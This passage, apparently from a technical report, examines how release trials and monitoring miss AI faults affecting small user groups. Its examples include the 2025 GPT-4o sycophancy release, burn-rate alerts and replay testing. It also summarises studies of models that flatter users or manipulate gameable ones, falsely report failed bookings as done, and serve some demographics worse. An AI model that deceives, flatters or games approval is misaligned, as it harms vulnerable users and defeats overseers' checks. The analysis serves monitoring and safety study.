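More data doesn't help if the trial measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Dilution cannot explain why the trial missed this failure, because it was not confined to one segment of users. The case is therefore useful for examining the metrics alone.

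OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model. It ran offline evaluations (sets of test questions) and had experts try the model by hand. It then ran an A/B test, which works much like a canary. A small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and product use with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and OpenAI released the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results.

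Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with current and former employees. This version stood out among several candidates in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much.

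The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users began complaining right away. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users noticed the fault within days, although the trial had missed it, partly because it was so widespread that many of them could compare their experiences.

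The measures failed because people often like being flattered. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, and ratings then counted in the model's favour in the A/B test. A larger or longer trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. A trial is a weak check if it uses the same kind of signal as the training, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on both.

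Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had this problem. If the March version was the trial's control, as seems likely, the trial could at best have shown that the new model was more sycophantic than a model that already flattered people.

Although the flattery was general, the worst harm may have fallen on a small group. Later that year, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In the spring, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not have examined the results for these users separately. Even if it had, some of the people most at risk might have given the flattering answers a thumbs-up.

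### Remedies and their drawbacks

The easiest improvement is to apply the labelling quotas described earlier to the canary. If the segment's normal failure rate is already well known, labelling all 250 of its daily conversations in the 5% canary, out of a budget of 10,000 labels a day, cuts the wait from 164 days to under two. If the operator has to measure the control at the same time and labels 250 of the segment's conversations there each day too, the test needs about 900 labels on each side and takes nearly four days. This adds no risk for users, but the daily budget covers only a few dozen segments at once.

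The operator could also put more of the segment into the canary. Raising the share of the segment's conversations from 5% to 8.2% would supply 410 in one day. Yakimenko advises against choosing canary users by location or user base because it skews the data and can make the service worse for a particular demographic. Assigning users at random within each segment and weighting the segments in the overall result corrects the skew. The fairness objection remains, because a small group that the model may already serve badly would encounter more of the company's mistakes.

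Longer trials, or soak periods, give slow faults time to appear, and Anthropic promised more of them after its problems in spring 2026. A two-week trial on 5% of traffic would probably have included many sessions left idle for an hour. But if the operator labels 1% of the segment's conversations, two weeks yield only 35 labels. KL and colleagues explain that long trials also delay later releases, some of which may contain fixes that users need.

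Traffic teeing, also called shadowing, tests the new version without exposing users to it. The operator sends the new version a copy of each request, but users see only the old version's answers. The operator can copy all of the segment's traffic, which in the running example supplies 410 conversations in about two hours. The method requires extra computing power and labels, and it can't show how users would react to the new answers. Google's guide adds that copied requests can interfere with the live system. For example, if both versions share a cache (a store of recent results), the new version may look faster than it is. An AI agent that sends emails or edits files would need a safe imitation of those tools.

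In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a version of this method that uses stored conversations. They take real conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

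OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. Across all 20 categories, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, but it usually did better where rates had changed by half or more.

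Replay could work well for small segments. A random sample of 82,000 conversations would include about 410 from the segment in the running example, but the operator could instead replay 410 conversations from that segment alone. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The example fault is far more common, at one extra failure per 5,000 conversations, but it would still go unnoticed among ordinary failures unless the operator split the results by segment. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as future work for finding rare and serious failures.

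Their sample also excludes business customers on the Enterprise plan, developers who reach the model through their own software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A blind user who sends photographs for the model to describe would be missing. To protect privacy, the researchers also removed identifiers linked to accounts, which would make it harder to split the results by traits recorded in those accounts.

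Replay would miss a fault that builds up over several turns, because the new model writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, however, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. A replay system with its own servers would also miss a fault in one type of live server. Replay uses only past conversations, so it will underrepresent people who stopped using the service because the old model worked badly for them.

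## Alert rules and synthetic users for small segments

After a canary release ends and the new version reaches everyone, the operator has to catch any remaining faults by monitoring the live service, usually with alerts on the error budget. Site reliability engineers designed these alerts for services with plenty of traffic and for failures that a program can count. A small segment has little traffic, and an AI model's failures are often bad answers, which are harder to count, so the alerts need changes.

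### Burn-rate alerts

The simplest alert compares the recent error rate with the target. Under a 99.9% SLO, it goes off whenever at least 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes. According to Google's guide, such an alert could go off 144 times a day on a service that still meets its SLO, because ten minutes at that error rate use only 0.02% of a month's error budget.

Engineers therefore measure how fast the service is using up its budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period:

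burn rate = error rate ÷ (1 − SLO)

With a 99.9% SLO over 30 days, an error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and the error budget lasts 30 days. At a 1% error rate, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. A complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

A single threshold can miss serious failures. In one of the guide's examples, an alert set at a burn rate of 36 over an hour never goes off at a rate of 35, which uses up the month's budget in 20.5 hours. The guide therefore recommends four rules, with high thresholds over short windows for fast failures and low thresholds over long windows for slow ones. Engineers set each threshold by deciding how much of the budget they are willing to lose before an alert goes off. For example, losing 2% of a 30-day (720-hour) budget in one hour means burning it at 0.02 × 720 = 14.4 times the sustainable rate.

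| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate under a 99.9% SLO | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 5% | Page |
| 1 day | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 10% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | Ticket |

A page calls an engineer at once, even at night, while a ticket waits for working hours. An alert goes off only when the burn rate is above the threshold over both windows. Because of the short window, the alert stops soon after a repair, even though the long average is still high. The alert can also go off before the full length of the long window has passed. A service that suddenly returns only errors crosses the 1.44% hourly limit after 52 seconds, according to SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, which describes how the music streaming company uses these four rules.

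### A complete failure that pages nobody

When one segment fails completely and nothing else is failing, the overall error rate equals that segment's share of requests. Each error rate in the table is therefore also the size of the smallest segment whose complete failure can trigger that rule.

The segment in the running example accounts for 0.5% of traffic. If all of its requests returned errors and no other requests did, the burn rate would be 5, which is below both paging thresholds. A ticket would open after 14.4 hours and about 3,000 failed requests. If the failure began on a Friday evening, the ticket would open on Saturday morning, and an engineer might not read it until Monday.

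A complete failure in a segment with 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests a day, produces a burn rate of 0.5, which never triggers an alert. After a month, it would have used only half of the error budget. Ordinary errors elsewhere change these results slightly. If the normal error rate is 0.05%, the larger segment's ticket opens after about seven hours, and the smaller segment's failure raises the overall burn rate to just under 1, where random variation may open a ticket.

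A segment's share of traffic can also be much smaller than its share of users. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann et al., 2020) reports that the most active users of Google's office software were 1,000 times as active as the least active. In one large group of users, the busiest 1% produced 62% of all events. People who rarely use a chatbot, perhaps because it serves them badly, therefore count for little in an SLO based on requests, and for even less if they stop sending requests during an outage.

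Hauer and colleagues propose counting time instead. The time from a user's successful request to their next request counts as "up", and the time after a failed request counts as "down". Long gaps (over 30 minutes for Gmail) don't count. Availability is the time up divided by all the time counted. This removes much of the bias towards heavy users, but a small group's failures are still diluted in the overall figure.

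### A separate SLO for each segment

The direct fix is to give each segment its own SLO and apply the four rules only to its requests. The segment in the example sends about 200 requests an hour, so the 1.44% threshold is 2.9 failures, and the alert pages an engineer after three failures in an hour. If every request fails, the third failure comes within about a minute.

Three failures in an hour can also happen by chance. At a normal error rate of 0.05%, the segment averages one failure every ten hours, and the chance of three or more in a given hour is about 0.015%. Across 1,000 segments of this size (one person can belong to several), a rule that checks each hour separately would raise about four false pages a day. A rule that continuously checks the past 60 minutes would raise about 11.

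The short window barely helps, because five minutes contain only about 17 requests, so a single failure already makes the failure rate 6%. SoundCloud goes against the advice in Google's guide and makes its fastest alert wait two minutes to filter out brief spikes. But a failure stays in the five-minute window for five minutes, so most of these false pages would still go out.

The problem is much worse for smaller segments. In the guide's example, a service gets ten requests an hour, so one failure produces an hourly error rate of 10%. That is a burn rate of 100 (the guide prints 1,000), and it uses 13.9% of the month's error budget. A thousand segments of that size would produce about 120 false pages a day.

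Requiring a minimum number of failures before an alert fires prevents many of these false pages. If the rule requires four failures in an hour instead of three, false pages from the 200-request segments drop from four a day to one every 11 days. Detecting a complete failure takes about 20 seconds longer. The minimum also prevents single failures from paging someone at night, when the same segment might send only 20 requests an hour.

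Requiring failures from several different users would be safer still. Google measures its large customers separately, and Hauer and colleagues describe one with more than 100,000 users whose success rate was much lower than other Gmail customers'. A few of its users had connected an outside program that could not handle large mailboxes and kept retrying. The problem was real, but counting failed requests greatly exaggerated its size.

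Other companies also monitor by customer. *How We Use Sloth to do SLO Monitoring and Alerting with Prometheus* describes software that creates these measurements and alerts for a customer's workspace when it starts and deletes them when it hibernates. Amazon's dashboards break errors down by customer to help staff find which customers a fault affects most, according to O'Shea's *Building dashboards for operational visibility*. Nobl9's *Tracking SLOs per Customer* shows the benefit with a service whose overall error rate stays below 2.5% while some customers' rates reach 5.9%, though Nobl9 sells software for this kind of monitoring.

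All of these companies split their data by account, which is easy because each customer has one. Welsh speakers and screen reader users are spread across thousands of accounts, so a per-customer SLO would dilute their failures too.

An operator can measure every segment separately while a program applies the same alert rules to all of them. For a system with 100 services or request types, Google's guide strongly discourages choosing alert windows and burn rates separately for each, because the work soon overwhelms the team. Shared rules avoid that work, but they behave very differently on ten requests an hour than on 10,000.

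The guide's solution is to group request types into five classes by importance. For example, logins have a 99.99% target, background checks for notifications have a 99% target, and hidden test features have none. An operator could not detect a segment's failure from these classes, because questions in Welsh and in English would fall into the same class. The operator could instead group segments by traffic, with one set of windows and minimum counts for each group. Engineers would then maintain three or four sets of settings for all 1,000 segments.

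Honeycomb's *Service Level Objectives (SLOs)* is more restrictive and recommends separate SLOs for low-volume parts of a service only if they are critical. That is a reasonable rule for deciding which failures should page someone. A failure that affects patients asking a chatbot about drug doses probably justifies paging an engineer at night, but a ticket could be enough for most other small segments.

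### Remedies for low traffic

The guide offers several other remedies for services with little traffic, and some suit a minority segment much better than others.

Lengthening the window works well for a segment with 200 requests an hour. Under the one-day rule, such a segment needs 15 failures in 24 hours to trigger an alert. A healthy one averages 2.4, so false alarms would be extremely rare even across 1,000 segments. A complete failure still produces 15 errors in less than five minutes. For segments of this size, an operator could reasonably use the one-day rule to page someone and switch off the one-hour rule. A segment with ten requests an hour is still too small, because one failure among its 240 daily requests exceeds the 0.3% threshold.

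For segments that small, the operator can lower the target. At 99%, a page requires two failures in an hour instead of one, and false pages from 1,000 such segments drop from about 120 a day to one every three days. The guide warns that changing a target is a product decision, because the target also determines when a team has to stop releasing new versions. For a minority segment, the operator would be tolerating ten times the failure rate it accepts for everyone else, only because the group is small. The operator could avoid this by loosening only the alert and still judging the segment against 99.9% over a longer period, such as a year.

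Combining segments into larger groups works well for detecting complete failures. A group of 50 segments with 200 requests an hour each has about five ordinary failures an hour. The alert sends a page only when there are more than 144 in an hour, so false pages almost never happen. If one segment fails completely, the group's error rate rises to about 2%, and the alert sends a page after about 40 minutes.

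The group can get too large, though. Beyond about 70 equal segments, the complete failure of one no longer triggers the fastest page. With 1,000 segments, it triggers only a ticket, after a day and a half. Partial failures are hard to detect even in smaller groups. If 5% of requests fail in one of 50 segments, the group's error rate rises only as much as when one of 1,000 segments fails completely. The guide suggests combining services that are likely to fail together, such as those that share a database. For an AI service, that could mean grouping languages that depend on the same speech recognition software.

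An operator can also change the product so that a single failure does less harm, for example by making the app retry automatically. If each attempt fails half the time, independently of the others, three attempts reduce the failure rate users see to 12.5%. Retries also remove most of the errors from the chart, so the operator should count failed attempts as well. They don't help when the model gives a fluent wrong answer, because the app detects no error.

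The last remedy is synthetic traffic, in which a program sends artificial requests to supplement the real ones. According to the guide, successful artificial requests can hide failing real ones. Suppose a segment sends ten real requests an hour, which all fail, and a program adds 2,000 artificial ones, which all succeed. The combined error rate is 0.5%, so the burn rate is 5 and a ticket opens after 14 hours. Charting real and artificial requests separately avoids this dilution.

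Synthetic requests are hard to make realistic. Hauer and colleagues write that despite years of effort, Google could not fully represent its real workloads with them. In one Gmail outage, only operations that used attachments failed, so a test that never opened an attachment would have passed. SoundCloud uses synthetic tests to judge whether it has met its availability goals, but does not page anyone when they fail. The tests take too long to detect low error rates, and a test track may play perfectly while a newly popular song does not.

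### When the failure is a bad answer

In the running example, the normal failure rate for bad answers is 2% instead of 0.05%, so the SLO has to be looser. With a 97.5% target, the two paging thresholds correspond to failure rates of 36% and 15%. A fault that raises the segment's failure rate to 6% has a burn rate of 2.4, so it can trigger only the three-day ticket.

If the operator labels every conversation in the segment, that ticket opens after about nine hours. If it labels 1%, it collects about 150 labels from the segment in three days, and four failures are enough to open a ticket. A healthy segment would reach four failures in about a third of three-day periods. The CUSUM chart described earlier is a better choice when labels are this scarce.

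With the standard settings, the fastest alert can never go off if the quality target is below about 93%. In the guide's example of a 90% target, even a complete outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour, and the rule requires 2%. An operator who aims for 90% good answers would get no page from that rule even if every answer were bad.

Scripted test users avoid several of these problems. The operator writes conversations for, say, an imaginary Welsh speaker, someone who dictates questions, or someone who returns to a session after lunch. A program then runs them against the live service and grades the answers. The operator knows which segment each test user belongs to and can choose questions with known answers. A program could also run the 410 conversations that the single test needs in an hour, while a clinic with 20 patients could take months to produce that many. The questions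 stay the same over a holiday, so the baseline is steadier.

Which faults synthetic users can catch depends on how many conversations they have. Twenty a day for each of 1,000 segments would add 2% to the running example's traffic. If an alert requires five bad answers out of 20, a fault that ruins half of a segment's answers almost always triggers it on the first day, with about one false alarm a month across all the segments. The same rule has less than a 1% chance per day of catching a rise in bad answers from 2% to 6%. Catching that rise reliably within a day would take about 740 conversations per segment, because monitoring 1,000 segments requires a stricter alert threshold. The total would be 740,000 conversations a day, or 74% of the service's real traffic.

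Repeating the same few questions is no substitute for asking many different ones. If a fault ruins the answers to 4% of the questions that users in a segment ask, a fixed set of 50 has a 13% chance of containing none of the affected questions, and repeating the set doesn't lower that chance. Replacing some questions each week would help, but the new ones may be easier or harder and shift the baseline.

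The grader can also be wrong. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* warns that judge models themselves need testing, and mentions that the choice of judge can matter when evaluating specific languages. Where possible, a simple program should do the grading, for example by checking that the answer is in Welsh and contains the right date.

### Published use of scripted tests

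Companies already run such tests, but there is little public evidence of what they catch in small segments. GitHub has more than 1,000 technical questions for testing its coding assistant, Copilot, and runs its tests against the live models every day. A program grades the simple answers, another model grades the complex ones, and staff routinely audit that model's grades. When results get worse, staff investigate and sometimes change the prompts. The tests cover several programming languages, which can be seen as segments, but GitHub doesn't report how many faults the daily tests have found.

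The clearest results by language come from outside the AI companies. In NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), ten chatbots answered questions about false news stories in seven languages. They repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. They also repeated more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. NewsGuard, which also sells services to AI companies, tests only this kind of failure.

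An audit like this can expose a large and lasting gap, but it is too small and infrequent to catch a new fault quickly. NewsGuard's standard method uses 30 prompts per model. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. At that rate, chance typically moves a 30-prompt result by about eight percentage points.

Daily tests have the same problem with sample size. MarginLab runs 50 coding tasks through Claude Code every day. *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, by qwesr123, reported that MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Because Claude Code solves around half of the 50 tasks, chance moves the daily score by about seven points, so detecting a drop that small requires pooling weeks of results. A separate test for each kind of user would need just as many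 tasks.

More frequent testing doesn't help if the tests leave out the conditions that cause the fault. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The following spring, its tests still missed the idle-session bug at first. To trigger it, a scripted user would have had to wait more than an hour and then continue the conversation. Even then, the test might have missed the bug, because Anthropic found that an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested public versions of the program.

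A much cheaper kind of test checks only whether the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of additional training.

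Chauvin and colleagues probed 189 access points to models hourly for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. They estimate that hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question mathematics test. Only 23% of the access points they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, returned the probabilities their method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this limitation by looking for inputs where a tiny change to the model greatly alters its answers. It reports tests of this approach on 131 access points.

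An operator could use these probes to watch segments defined by how the service processes a request. It could send the letter "x" to every type of server each hour and investigate any type whose probabilities suddenly moved while the others stayed the same. A shift wouldn't show whether the answers had become worse, so the operator would then need to run the scripted users on that type of server. A one-letter probe would also have missed the idle-session bug, because the model had not changed.

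## Experiments in which language models treat some users worse

The faults described so far came mostly from bugs, bad releases and faulty servers. A model can also treat a few users worse because of how its developer trained it, even when the servers work properly and nobody intended the result. Researchers have produced this behaviour in the laboratory. They have also found it in released models by changing only what a prompt reveals about the user.

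### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small, already safety-trained open model from Meta. In each round, the model answered 160 conversation openers per setting, and another model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of answers as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both.

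In the four settings, simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, asked an assistant to book tickets with a broken tool, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. At first, all of these users were "gameable", meaning a harmful answer could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging addictions and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medicine from work, the chatbot called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory.

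Williams and colleagues then attached notes to each therapy conversation, describing a few users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the trained model acted harmfully towards them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of vulnerable users shrank.

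Such a small group can influence training because the method uses only the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. About three of every 160 conversations would involve a gameable user, but those three can easily be among the ten with the highest ratings.

The model needs some cue to tell the users apart, though the cue can be arbitrary. One variant had equal numbers of gameable and other users, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster in this variant than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another variant, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to judge from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

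A vague cue would probably not be enough when only 2% of users are gameable. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point of approval from a gameable user and loses one point from anyone else. The answer raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Without the cue, the odds of that are 1 to 49, so the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A note describing someone as "extremely trusting of the chatbot therapist's advice" could meet that standard, but a slightly needy tone might not.

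The harmed users give high ratings, so this failure is harder to detect than one hidden only by averaging over all users. An operator who split satisfaction scores by segment would see the gameable users' scores rise.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Even when standard safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to a subtler manipulation, steering users away from making them.

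Standard safety benchmarks also failed to detect the problem. The models trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions lacked the cue. Adding safety examples to the training improved some scores but did not make the therapy chatbot much less harmful. A model acting as judge could recognise the overt harm, but only when it read answers to conversations like those used in training, and outside testers rarely have such conversations.

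### How far the result extends

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the notes about them were unusually blunt, so the experiments show that training on approval can cause targeted harm, but not how often it does so in real products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) offers some evidence from training on real users' "Love" reactions. The most heavily trained version of the model used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, because messages such as "bye, sending love!" had attracted those reactions. This shows a model exploiting real people's approval, as the GPT-4o release also showed, although the behavior was harmless and not aimed at particular users.

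Larger models are not reliably safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with half of the users gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model became towards gameable users than towards the rest. Larger models developed a smaller gap in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap) but a larger one in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

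To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting more like the therapy setting, one feature at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after the researchers also added explicit notes about vulnerability and removed differences in writing style. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at exploiting subtle signs, such as a wish for validation.

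A safety test before training would not have predicted which models went wrong. Three models from the Qwen family started the therapy experiment with no gap and ended with very different gaps. Most of the seven safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either. The sycophancy benchmark strongly predicted it, but only in the advice setting. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment can't show how today's much larger models would behave. It also split users equally between groups, so it provides little evidence about very small groups.

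### Changing only the description of the user

Researchers can also test a finished model by repeatedly asking it the same question with different descriptions of the user. If the answers differ consistently between descriptions, the description caused the difference.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school science. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. A control condition had no biography.

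Claude 3 Opus failed to choose an answer 10.9% of the time for foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% in the control condition. Both rates were below 2% for Llama 3 and below 0.2% for GPT-4. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with under 1% of its replies to highly educated users.

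A further test varied the education and country in the biographies but kept the hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
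| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, although neither low education nor Iranian origin alone lowered it by more than four points. A monitor that split results only by education or only by country would have hidden most of this drop by averaging it with other users' results.

Llama's results need a different explanation, because it lost 21 points even for a highly educated American. Any biography seems to have distracted it. If the researchers had compared its scores only with the control condition, this would have looked like prejudice against whichever group they tested.

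Claude may sometimes have treated the biography as a role to play. Asked about investing, it answered as if it were the villager in the biography: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Such a reply still leaves the user without an answer, but role-playing is a different fault from deciding that the user couldn't understand one. In other replies, Claude clearly addressed the user and declined because the question seemed outside the user's experience.

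Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually introduce themselves this way and that model-written biographies can be caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. In one biography, a Russian named Alexei says that he speaks English "but not fancy, yes?"

### Code for politically sensitive groups

A prompt can also describe the organisation that will use the answer. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each under 121 descriptions of the client, such as "a financial institution based in Taiwan". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model.

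Another model graded the code for security flaws, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded. When the prompt included no description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable, a relative increase of over 40%. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some refused cases, it had already written a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning.

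The refusals are too frequent to be chance, but the Tibet figure is weaker evidence. Each description received 250 responses, and 27.2% is 68 of 250. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so 120 comparisons would produce three or four such gaps even if the descriptions had no effect. CrowdStrike reports that several descriptions had statistically significant effects but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. But it would be a strange coincidence if chance alone produced gaps for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong in particular.

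Press reports two months earlier had given somewhat different figures. The Decoder reported that about 23% of the code was flawed in ordinary cases, and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported 42.1% for projects linked to Islamic State. The Islamic State figure is harder to explain by Chinese politics alone, since developers almost anywhere would train a model to be wary of the group.

The test can show that the words changed the code but not whether anyone intended this, and the reasons are still disputed. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated tasks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the findings pointed to combined threats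 of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD, 2025). Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about degraded code of this kind "largely without evidence".

CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

An affected customer might not notice the problem. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community, with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

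### Newer models

Later tests suggest that outright refusals have become rarer but that differences in quality persist. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals to answer medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The percentages fit a test of about 400 questions per language, which would mean 16 refusals by GPT-4o and two by GPT-5.4. The difference is encouraging but small, and refusal counts don't include bad answers.

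*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers were consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A model graded the answers and might have been biased toward some languages. To check for this, the researchers translated English answers into Hindi and Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored better.

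Users who write in imperfect English also get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. Moving one step on a four-step scale for a single aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, changed answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. A tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21 points, so going from the worst spelling to the best could improve answers more than switching to a much larger model.

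Some of this gap may come from lost information. At the lowest level for content, the translator was instructed to produce vague or off-topic ideas, and a model can't answer a request it can't understand. But spelling and punctuation errors, which usually leave the meaning intact, also had a relatively large effect. The grading was imprecise, as the judge model's scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with people's scores.

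How a user reveals a trait can matter as much as the trait itself. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences on sensitive topics. Qwen never refused, but Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when it was told that the user was Black than when it was told that the user was white. Phrasing the instruction in African American English almost eliminated that gap, though the answers became slightly more negative in tone.

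Only 38 of these 1,743 "refusals" were explicit, and the rest were evasions such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Haq and Saldías also used a single instruction for each dialect, so its wording may have affected the results regardless of the dialect.

Revealing a trait can also make answers safer. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models 97 questions from an eating disorder forum, posing each question with 16 different user biographies and with none. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography. Explicit signs of an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

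Some users got less protective answers than others, and the gap was largest for body size. A heavier user could ask the same dangerous question as a thinner one and get a less protective answer. This pattern fits a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. However, the model that graded the answers was also given the biographies, so some of the gap could come from stereotype bias in the grading.

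None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment on the latest versions of Claude or GPT, so it is unknown whether Claude's 26-point gap has closed. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that unequal treatment still occurs in open models released in 2026.

### From test prompts to real users

Estimating how many people are affected would require knowing how often real users reveal these traits and what they ask when they do, but researchers set both in advance in these experiments. A less educated user may never mention schooling, or may ask questions that the model handles well. Another may reveal their education level in every message through spelling and phrasing.

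Memory features make the artificial biographies more realistic, because they can add facts from old conversations to a new prompt. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put user profiles into the memory of 15 models and tested how well the models understood emotions. Performance changed significantly in 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Several strong models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers.

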